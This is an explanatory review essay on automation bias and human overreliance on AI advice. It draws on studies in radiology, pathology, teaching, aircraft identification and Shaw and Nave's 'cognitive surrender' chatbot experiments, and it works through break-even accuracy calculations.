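Eye tracking provides more direct evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at these cases less often and more briefly, so at least some of their omission errors probably came from not looking properly rather than from seeing something suspicious and deferring to the AI.

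Checking an AI's output less closely is sometimes reasonable. If one in every 1,000 images that an AI clears contains a cancer, a radiologist who spends an extra minute on each cleared image works nearly 17 hours for one more chance to find a cancer. To judge whether the time saved is worth the errors, we need to compare work done with and without the AI.

### Planted errors in breast imaging

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with the help of suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion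 was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The suggestions clearly influenced the radiologists strongly. It is less clear how much harm they did, because the experiment had no condition without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of those 12 mammograms correctly without AI, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If the 12 were unusually hard and they would have rated only 40% correctly, the drop was 20 points.

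In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave twenty radiology residents 15 written case descriptions, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, some residents saw an estimate that agreed with expert opinion and others saw one that contradicted it. The ten residents early in their training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time with a good estimate and 45.3% with a bad one. In the cases that described a cancer, they made 23 of 25 decisions correctly (92%) with good estimates and 12 of 25 (48%) with bad ones. The ten advanced residents were hardly affected, scoring 90.7% and 89.3%. They also had less confidence in the bad estimates, giving them a median rating of 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among the less experienced residents.

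Advanced residents resisted bad advice, while Dratsch's very experienced radiologists often did not. One likely reason is that the residents read written descriptions of the findings. The wrong risk estimates they saw also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. A low risk figure looks absurd beside a written description of an obviously malignant lump, but a radiologist interpreting a faint shadow can more easily see it as the AI suggests. Experience probably protects people best when the error is large and the evidence against it is plain.

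### What doctors do with their own evidence

Rosbach and colleagues found smaller losses in pathology. Their 28 trained participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images in each round. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they replaced correct estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

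The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much in the final answers as the participants' own first estimates. Its influence grew when time was short, but even then the participants' own estimates counted for slightly more. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, after Tversky and Kahneman's finding that a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. An AI's estimate is far from irrelevant, though. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI a weight of

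*w* = σ²(human) / (σ²(human) + σ²(AI))

where σ is the standard deviation of each one's errors. If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate, the weight should be 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large, it should be 0.8, and a pathologist who settles on a number halfway between the two is relying on the AI too little. More experienced participants depended on the AI less, which is only an advantage if their own estimates were good enough to justify it.

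Knowing about AI does not eliminate automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though all of them had received training in AI literacy. The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

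In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) investigated whether doctors would correct an AI once treatment results contradicted it. In their first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 out of 100 for both groups.

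The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Their own choices helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover and 48% of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A doctor who just counted recoveries under each label would have thought the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the doctors had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but on average they left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated.

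In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors rated it at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones. The labels can directly explain the 20-point difference, but not why doctors thought a useless drug worked fairly well on patients the AI had described as poor candidates. Vinas and colleagues attribute that to an illusion of causality, in which people see many patients take a drug and recover, and credit the drug.

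It is also uncertain how much the AI mattered, because neither experiment had a condition in which the labels came from a person. Members of the public had shown the same pattern in the team's earlier experiments, which had not explicitly attributed the labels to AI. The doctors' attitudes to AI also made no measurable difference, so the doctors may have been willing to trust any classification. Vinas and colleagues accept that this could have been reasonable, since the disease was invented and doctors learn to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to. That justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, for which the doctors only had to judge how well the drug had worked.

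### Teachers and the AI label

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers deferred to AI more than to other people. Each teacher saw a student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was randomly labelled as a colleague's or an AI's. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh. Others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks.

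When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers' own marks were 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. When the suggested mark was lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

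The AI label therefore added some error, but most of the error was there without it. Teachers with the checklist were still off by well over a point when they believed that a colleague had made the mistake. That remaining error comes from an ordinary human bias towards a number already on the page, which would affect schools even if every marker were a person.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers left the AI's harsh marks unchanged because harshness made the grader look competent. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers rated the graders' ability only after marking the work, and on average they rated the human as more able than the AI under both kinds of error. It therefore seems unlikely that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more competent than the human.

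The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. This fits Maynard's prediction that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Each teacher marked only one exercise, with a three-point error, so the result may not extend to smaller errors or to marks near the pass mark.

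### Identifying aircraft

Military personnel have made fatal errors both by relying too heavily on automated systems and by rejecting their correct output. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because an automated system misidentified aircraft and standard practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

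Horowitz and Kahn studied a simple version of the task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, described either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time, those with somewhat more background switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as automation bias among people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident.

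Switching is not necessarily an error, though. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the switching rate includes both good and bad changes. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice identifications, barely better than a coin toss. It is sensible for someone that unsure to take advice from a system that has passed extensive tests.

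In a follow-up that separated good advice from bad, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched answers in 8.5% of cases when testing was complete and 4.6% when it was still in progress, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' training may be the reason, but they also took the test three years later and were better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of practice answers right against the public's 52%. They were still better at resisting wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

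The follow-up also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would be severe underreliance, but this figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, yet they count 1,592 trials for the public. All the easier rounds with AI advice would come to about 1,560 (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9), so the total appears to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. Someone who was already right and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

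### AI in routine use

Radiologists caught more cancers with AI support in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening. AI might have been expected to make screening worse if professionals followed wrong suggestions as often in practice as in some of these experiments. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women under both methods, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

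The first two percentages depend on how many cancers radiologists found at screening and how many came to light before the next round. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening and another 1.55 appeared later, so they caught 80.5% of the total. Under the standard method, they found 5.0 and another 1.76 appeared later. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the drop in later cancers was too small to be statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. Still, the trial is strong evidence that AI support did not make radiologists worse at finding cancer overall.

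Sánchez also describes a trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy in 685 patients. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the AI's help and in 40.4% without it.

Results are less encouraging for other tools. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Sánchez cites an independent test of a sepsis-prediction model already in use at hospitals. The model scored only 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doctors can also make too little use of a good system. In a randomised trial of written diagnostic cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

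Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in real consultations. At two hospitals in western China, their chatbot questioned patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report suggesting a diagnosis and tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own than for patients who had not used it. To check whether specialists were copying the chatbot, the researchers used a statistical classifier to try to distinguish notes on patients who had used it from notes on those who had not, and the classifier did little better than chance.

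Tao and colleagues see this as compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is evidence against a wholesale change in what specialists wrote, but it reveals little about overreliance. The report and the specialist's note agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of cases, and in most of the others the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Across the parts of the notes that the researchers compared, the two disagreed outright in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. If the chatbot was wrong in 4% of cases and specialists followed it in half of those, only 2% of notes would have changed, and the classifier would almost certainly miss a change that small. When the chatbot was right, a specialist who copied its diagnosis would have written the same thing as one who worked it out independently. The suggestions probably had some influence, since 63 of the 111 specialists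 named them as one of the most valuable features.

### How both kinds of result can hold

An AI can mislead people badly when it is wrong and still make them more accurate on average. With *q*₁ and *q*₀ as before, for a person's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and *h* for their accuracy alone, the AI helps if it is right more often than

*a** = (*h* − *q*₀) / (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

For Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, *q*₁ was about 0.8 and *q*₀ about 0.2. The experiment did not measure how often they would have been right alone, but if we guess 65%, the AI would have to be right more than 75% of the time to help them. In the main part of the experiment it was right on 28 of 40 mammograms, or 70%, which would lower their accuracy to 62%. An AI that was right 95% of the time would raise it to 77%, even if they got no better at catching its errors.

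Experiments of this kind may understate overreliance, because Dratsch's participants saw many errors and people who see fewer may check less. But they can also overstate the harm it does. Researchers often plant errors in cases that experts would normally get right, because otherwise there would be little harm to measure. A real AI is likely to make many of its mistakes on cases that are hard for people too. Following the AI does less harm in those cases, because the doctor had a fair chance of being wrong anyway.

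The experimental settings also differ from clinical practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas doctors in a consultation are still asking questions and forming ideas. Participants in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Doctors have more reason to be careful with real patients but less time to do so in a busy clinic, so it isn't obvious which way this affects the results.

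Field trials have a different weakness because they usually compare totals. Radiologists with AI support in the Swedish trial still missed nearly a fifth of the cancers, and researchers cannot tell from the totals how many of those the radiologists would have noticed without seeing the AI's assessment. Researchers could find out by running the AI on the mammograms of women in the comparison group without showing anyone the results. They could then take the cancers that the AI rated as low risk and compare how many the radiologists found in each group. If radiologists working without AI found more of them, the difference would measure overreliance in routine screening, even though the AI improved detection overall. The answer might be imprecise, because only about 80 cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group and about 90 in the other.

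## Taking a ready answer instead of thinking

Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers" because they tend to avoid hard thinking when something easier seems good enough. They stop thinking once they have an acceptable answer, and a chatbot can provide one for almost any question, including many to which a person would once have said "I don't know". A radiologist is supposed to look at the mammogram whatever the software suggests, but someone who asks a chatbot a question at home has no such duty and may be asking precisely to avoid working out the answer.

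### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theory, which Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people often prefer not to use it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Gideon Nave of the Wharton School illustrates the difference with two calculations. Most people know at once what 2 + 2 is, but multiplying 1,347 by 12 takes work, and they may not bother unless someone pays them.

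The Cognitive Reflection Test is a common measure of whether people make the effort to think. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The usual interpretation is that the answer of 10 cents comes from System 1, and that people who get the question wrong did not check it with System 2.

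In *What does the CRT measure?*, Levy (2022) gives several reasons to doubt this. People who choose the tempting answers don't describe themselves as especially trusting of their intuition. When other researchers gave the test as multiple choice without the tempting answers, participants still failed 27% of trials, so the questions are harder than they look. Some people also find the right answer intuitively. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys criticises dual-process models for assuming that certain responses can come only from deliberation. In *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that researchers have to test how far a given process has the features of either system.

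The two systems are still a convenient shorthand. But a wrong answer alone doesn't show how much thinking went into it, so it's hard to tell whether someone using a chatbot has stopped thinking.

### Offloading and surrender

Cognitive offloading means delegating a definite task to a tool while staying in charge of the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI answer with little scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. A couple who work out mortgage payments on a calculator still decide which costs to include. If they ask a chatbot whether they can afford the house and believe the reply, they have delegated that decision too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly argues that calculators and search engines left the reasoning in schoolwork to students, but that students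 can now hand it to generative AI.

However, people do not necessarily check a calculator's answers closely. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that sometimes added 15% to the answer, so that 1994 minus 1942 came to 60 instead of 52. Only 21% of those who used it for that subtraction showed any suspicion, by entering the problem again or correcting the result. On a harder division problem, 7% did. When the researchers raised the error to 120%, so that two dates in the same century appeared more than 100 years apart, 61% showed suspicion. A chance to win a gift card improved students' scores in general but did not make them more suspicious.

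People accepted ready answers uncritically before AI. This does little harm with calculators, which almost never give a wrong answer unless someone presses the wrong key. More importantly, people can hand over more of a problem to an AI system, including the choice of method, whereas someone using a calculator still has to decide, for example, to subtract.

### Three experiments with a doctored chatbot

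Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind. Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked and then type any answer. For each puzzle, the researchers had secretly set the chatbot at random to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

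In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave report this as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15, although the percentages above give a loss of 14.3.

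The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants counted as following it probably already had the same answer in mind. The drop in accuracy measures harm better, although it averages over all the puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chat.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected the deadline to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people consulted it about as often with the deadline (50% of the time) as without it (54%). The deadline lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on a puzzle without the chatbot and 13 points on puzzles with it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those facing the deadline solved 71% of puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People with neither a chatbot nor a deadline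 solved 47%.

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The same participants received both the payment and the feedback, so the experiment could not separate their effects. They also scored 22 points higher than the control group on a puzzle without the chatbot, so much of the improvement may have come from trying harder in general.

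People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to accept its wrong answers. They rated their trust after the puzzles, however, so the ratings may partly reflect how the session went. Participants who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, lost less accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. In the second experiment, frequent and infrequent users of the chatbot had similar intelligence scores, so intelligence seems to have helped people catch errors more than it discouraged them from consulting the chatbot. This is some evidence against Maynard's prediction that sophisticated users are more vulnerable, although skill at puzzles is only one kind of sophistication.

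Shaw and Nave also tried to count how often people surrendered. Across the three experiments, they looked at the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They classified the 73.2% of cases in which the person gave the chatbot's answer as surrender, and the 19.7% in which the person rejected it and solved the puzzle as offloading. In the rest, the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification depends on the person's final answer, but surrender is defined by how the person reached it. Someone who worked carefully through the puzzle and made the usual mistake therefore counts as having surrendered. The "offloading" label is also odd, because a person who rejects the chatbot's answer and works out their own has done the main task themselves.

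### How often the chatbot has to be right

A gain of 25 points and a loss of 15 imply that the chatbot helps on average if it is right more often than

15 / (25 + 15) = 37.5%

The break-even point is 36% with the unrounded figures. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved more of the puzzles overall, about 51% compared with 46% for people without it.

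Someone who copied the chatbot blindly would break even only if it matched their own accuracy of 46%. The participants' break-even point was lower because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. They still used some judgment, though they were not very good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone, as the third experiment illustrates.

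| Condition | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who received payment and feedback were the most accurate in every column. They therefore had less to gain from the chatbot's right answers and more to lose from its wrong ones, so they needed a better chatbot to benefit from using it.

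People tend to check a reliable aid less closely than an erratic one, so they would probably behave differently if the chatbot were right more or less often. All these figures leave out that change in behavior.

### Losing "I don't know"

Sometimes the best answer is to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives, and participants could decline to answer any of them. Few online texts mention such details, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got the answers wrong.

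The most striking results come from different experiments. In Study 1b, which used pre-recorded AI answers, the share of responses amounting to "I don't know" fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. Across Studies 2 to 4, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it among participants with no money at stake. The researchers measured confidence only in Study 2, where it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, again with no money at stake. Participants in that study said "I don't know" less often even without AI, and the rate fell from 17% to 1% with it. Asking them how confident they were may have encouraged them to guess.

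People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. Their accuracy was close to what they would have scored by copying every AI answer, which is between about 6% and 11%. One of the 18 pre-recorded answers said the turtle is green, which the scoring key accepts. Another said a football team's shirts were white with blue trim, and the key accepts "white", so the exact score depends on how much of that answer a person wrote down.

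In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. With AI, these participants got 14% to 17% of the questions right, better than those with no money at stake but well below people without AI. In Study 3, when the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. At those rates, the average participant with money at stake would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

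In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, as a search engine's summary does. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% with no money at stake, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

### A lower threshold or higher confidence?

Before answering a question, people have to decide whether they know enough to answer at all. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer in front of them lowers the threshold for that decision. Where the threshold ought to be depends on the stakes. If a right answer earns *G*, a wrong one costs *L* and declining earns nothing, it pays to answer when the probability of being right is above

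*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering is better than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer costs nothing, any chance of being right is enough. By that standard, people with no money at stake were not wrong to stop saying "I don't know", but they made a mistake when they gave up correct answers of their own.

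People may have kept the same threshold and become confident enough to pass it. In Study 2, people who had both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. Anyone who really thinks an answer is 73.5% likely to be right should give it when the threshold is 50%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing equally confident people with and without AI. If people who are 40% sure of an answer give it when they have AI but decline when they don't, the threshold has changed.

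There is good evidence that AI raises people's confidence more than it should. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised confidence from 65.3 to 77.0, about 12 points, while overall accuracy rose by about 5. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers. In the third experiment, confidence still partly predicted accuracy, as each additional 10 points went with 22% higher odds of being right.

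Those chatbots were deliberately unreliable, but people also misjudge how well they themselves do with ordinary ones. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people did better with ChatGPT, but they all overestimated how well they had done. The extra confidence may not last beyond the task, since in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people planning events became more confident about how they had done on the current task, but this did not carry over to the next one.

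### When the AI is usually right

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense if the AI is right. Levy's work offers a stronger defence, since he argues that a detective with misleading evidence can rationally identify the wrong culprit. He suggests that some people fail the bat-and-ball question because its wording seems to recommend 10 cents, and they reasonably defer to the recommendation. Shaw and Nave's participants received an explicit recommendation from a chatbot, and nobody had told them that the researchers had tampered with it.

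If an AI were right 95% of the time and people treated it as they did in the first experiment, they would solve 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone. Wrong advice would lower their score by less than one percentage point compared with working alone, while failing to use right answers would lower it by nearly 28 points compared with always following the AI. With an AI that accurate, underreliance would be a far more serious problem than surrender.

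Deference is harder to defend when checking is easy. It takes a few seconds to see that 10 cents cannot be right, and people rejected twice as many wrong answers when they had payment and feedback. Many of them evidently could have checked but had not bothered. To defer sensibly, people also need some idea of how reliable the AI is on that kind of question. Steven Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people may begin by delegating tasks AI does well, such as writing code, and then slip into trusting it where it does worse.

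Another objection is that Marcoccia and colleagues exaggerated the harm by choosing questions the AI would get wrong. When they tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them got the question about the character's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. Someone who copied a model that got four of the six questions right would score 67%, far above the 27.5% that people managed alone, so the fall in accuracy is a poor guide to everyday harm. The researchers say they wanted to isolate how people behave, and wrong answers helped because nobody could then explain the drop in "I don't know" answers as delegation to a reliable tool.

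The study did not test whether "I don't know" answers disappear as completely when the AI is usually right. They probably would, since people would have more reason to trust it. Whether that mattered would depend on how much harm a wrong answer did. If people got 90% of the film questions right when the AI was right, which is a guess, the AI would need to be right on only about 23% of questions for people to be as accurate as they were without it. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, and declining scored zero, the break-even point would rise to about 39%, because people without AI avoid some losses by declining. An AI accurate enough to help in a pub quiz could therefore still harm someone who relied on it to measure out medicine.

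### Does "System 3" explain more?

Shaw and Nave propose that AI now functions as a third system of thought, System 3, which operates outside the brain and can supplement or replace intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). Nave reasons that AI can seem as analytical as System 2 while taking almost as little effort as System 1. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, discusses a rival proposal called System 0, in which AI shapes what people notice before they start to think. The paper adds that System 0 still lacks direct empirical validation.

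Older accounts of advice-taking explain much of the same evidence. If people follow advisers they trust, especially when unsure of their own answer, they will do worse when a trusted chatbot is wrong and become warier once feedback exposes its errors. Shaw and Nave argue that their third experiment helps distinguish surrender from a simple habit of deference, because feedback about errors should weaken such a habit. But the habit did weaken, since people with feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers as people without it. Anchoring explains the evidence less well. Someone anchored on a wrong number should end up between that number and their own estimate, whereas these participants often copied the whole answer. Many of the film answers, such as a hairstyle, weren't numbers.

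Marcoccia and colleagues find their participants' deference striking because people normally move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. The comparison is loose because that figure assumes people have their own estimate to average with the advice, and someone with no idea what colour the turtle is doesn't have one.

Shaw and Nave's theory is also hard to refute. It allows people to adopt an AI answer immediately, check it first, override it, or accept it and find reasons afterwards, so almost any behaviour fits. Sherman and Klein raise similar doubts about De Neys's version of dual-process theory, and adding a third system makes the problem worse. Shaw and Nave's theory does draw attention to the possibility that people may consult an adviser before they have thought about the question at all, which judge–adviser experiments usually rule out by asking for a first estimate.

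Neither study compared AI with a human adviser, so they cannot show that people defer more readily to AI. Researchers could test this by offering the same right and wrong answers from a chatbot, a maths teacher and a printed answer sheet, and recording whether people attempt each puzzle before looking. If people skip the attempt equally often with all three, "System 3" is a new name for taking advice. If they skip it more often with the chatbot, even when they consider all three equally reliable and easy to consult, the case for a third system would be stronger.

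## Predicting where an AI system will be wrong

An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be nearly perfect on some kinds of question and no better than chance on others. A person who knew where it was weak could check those answers and accept the rest. Hardly anyone has a list of an AI's weak spots, so people guess where it is weak from the answers they have seen, much as they would with another person.

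### Inferring skill from one answer

If a colleague solves a difficult equation, nobody asks whether they can add. Psychologists who design tests describe this regularity with a simple formula. The chance that a person of ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

Someone with an even chance on a question of difficulty 2 must have an ability of 2, and so has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0. This inference holds only if everyone finds the same questions hard. That is roughly true of people within a school subject, because they learn the easier steps first and use them in the harder ones. AI systems learn differently, and a question that most people find easy can be hard for them. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier".

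*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, argued for set answers to tricky reasoning questions. When the set answer was true, the model made false statements in only 23 conversations, about 5% of the total. Eleven of these were about whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The model argued for the right answer but repeatedly got the scaled height of Mount Everest wrong, in one case putting it at about 0.15 mm on a 57 mm ball. The correct figure is about 0.04 mm, which a pupil who understands proportions can work out from the sizes of Everest and the Earth. A reader impressed by the rest of the argument would have had little reason to check that number.

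*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own.

### How a better model can do worse

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures these inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections used to test AI, and covered subjects from law to literature.

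For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected of the other. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's expectations, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 examples. BERT could partly predict when people would revise their estimates from the wording of the two questions and whether the AI system had correctly answered the one they saw, so people evidently generalise in fairly consistent ways.

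Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain why it matters whether people can predict where a model will be wrong. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question. But a user who sees Model B do advanced calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it questions of all three types, while a user of Model A gives it only arithmetic. With 100 questions of each type, Model A gets 100 out of 100 right and Model B gets 200 out of 300.

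Whether the user of Model B is worse off depends on what mistakes cost. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, Model A earns 100 points and Model B earns

200 − 100*L*

Model B is therefore the better choice only if a mistake does less harm than a right answer does good. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used their data to estimate which questions people would give to real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them, because a short interaction left people overconfident.

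These were predictions from a model of people's beliefs, and no participant handed over any work. The AI models are also old now, and an AI model with fewer gaps gives people fewer chances to make this mistake. But fewer gaps could make people more confident, and so less prepared for the gaps that remain.

### Judging AI by what people find easy

The same habit can make people expect too little of an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume the tasks humans find hard are also hard for an AI, so they treat its failure on an easy task, or its success on a hard one, as strong evidence of its general ability. In their lab experiments, this distorted people's beliefs about AI and could lead to poor decisions about using it.

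Suppose, using invented figures, that competent accountants get a simple sum wrong 2% of the time and incompetent ones 40% of the time. Someone who thinks an accountant is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and then sees a mistake in a simple sum, should be 95% sure that the accountant is incompetent. Now suppose that a good AI system gets such sums wrong 10% of the time and a poor one 15%. The same mistake should make the person only 60% sure that the AI is poor. If they reason as they would about an accountant, they may abandon a good system because of a slip that is weak evidence about the rest of its work.

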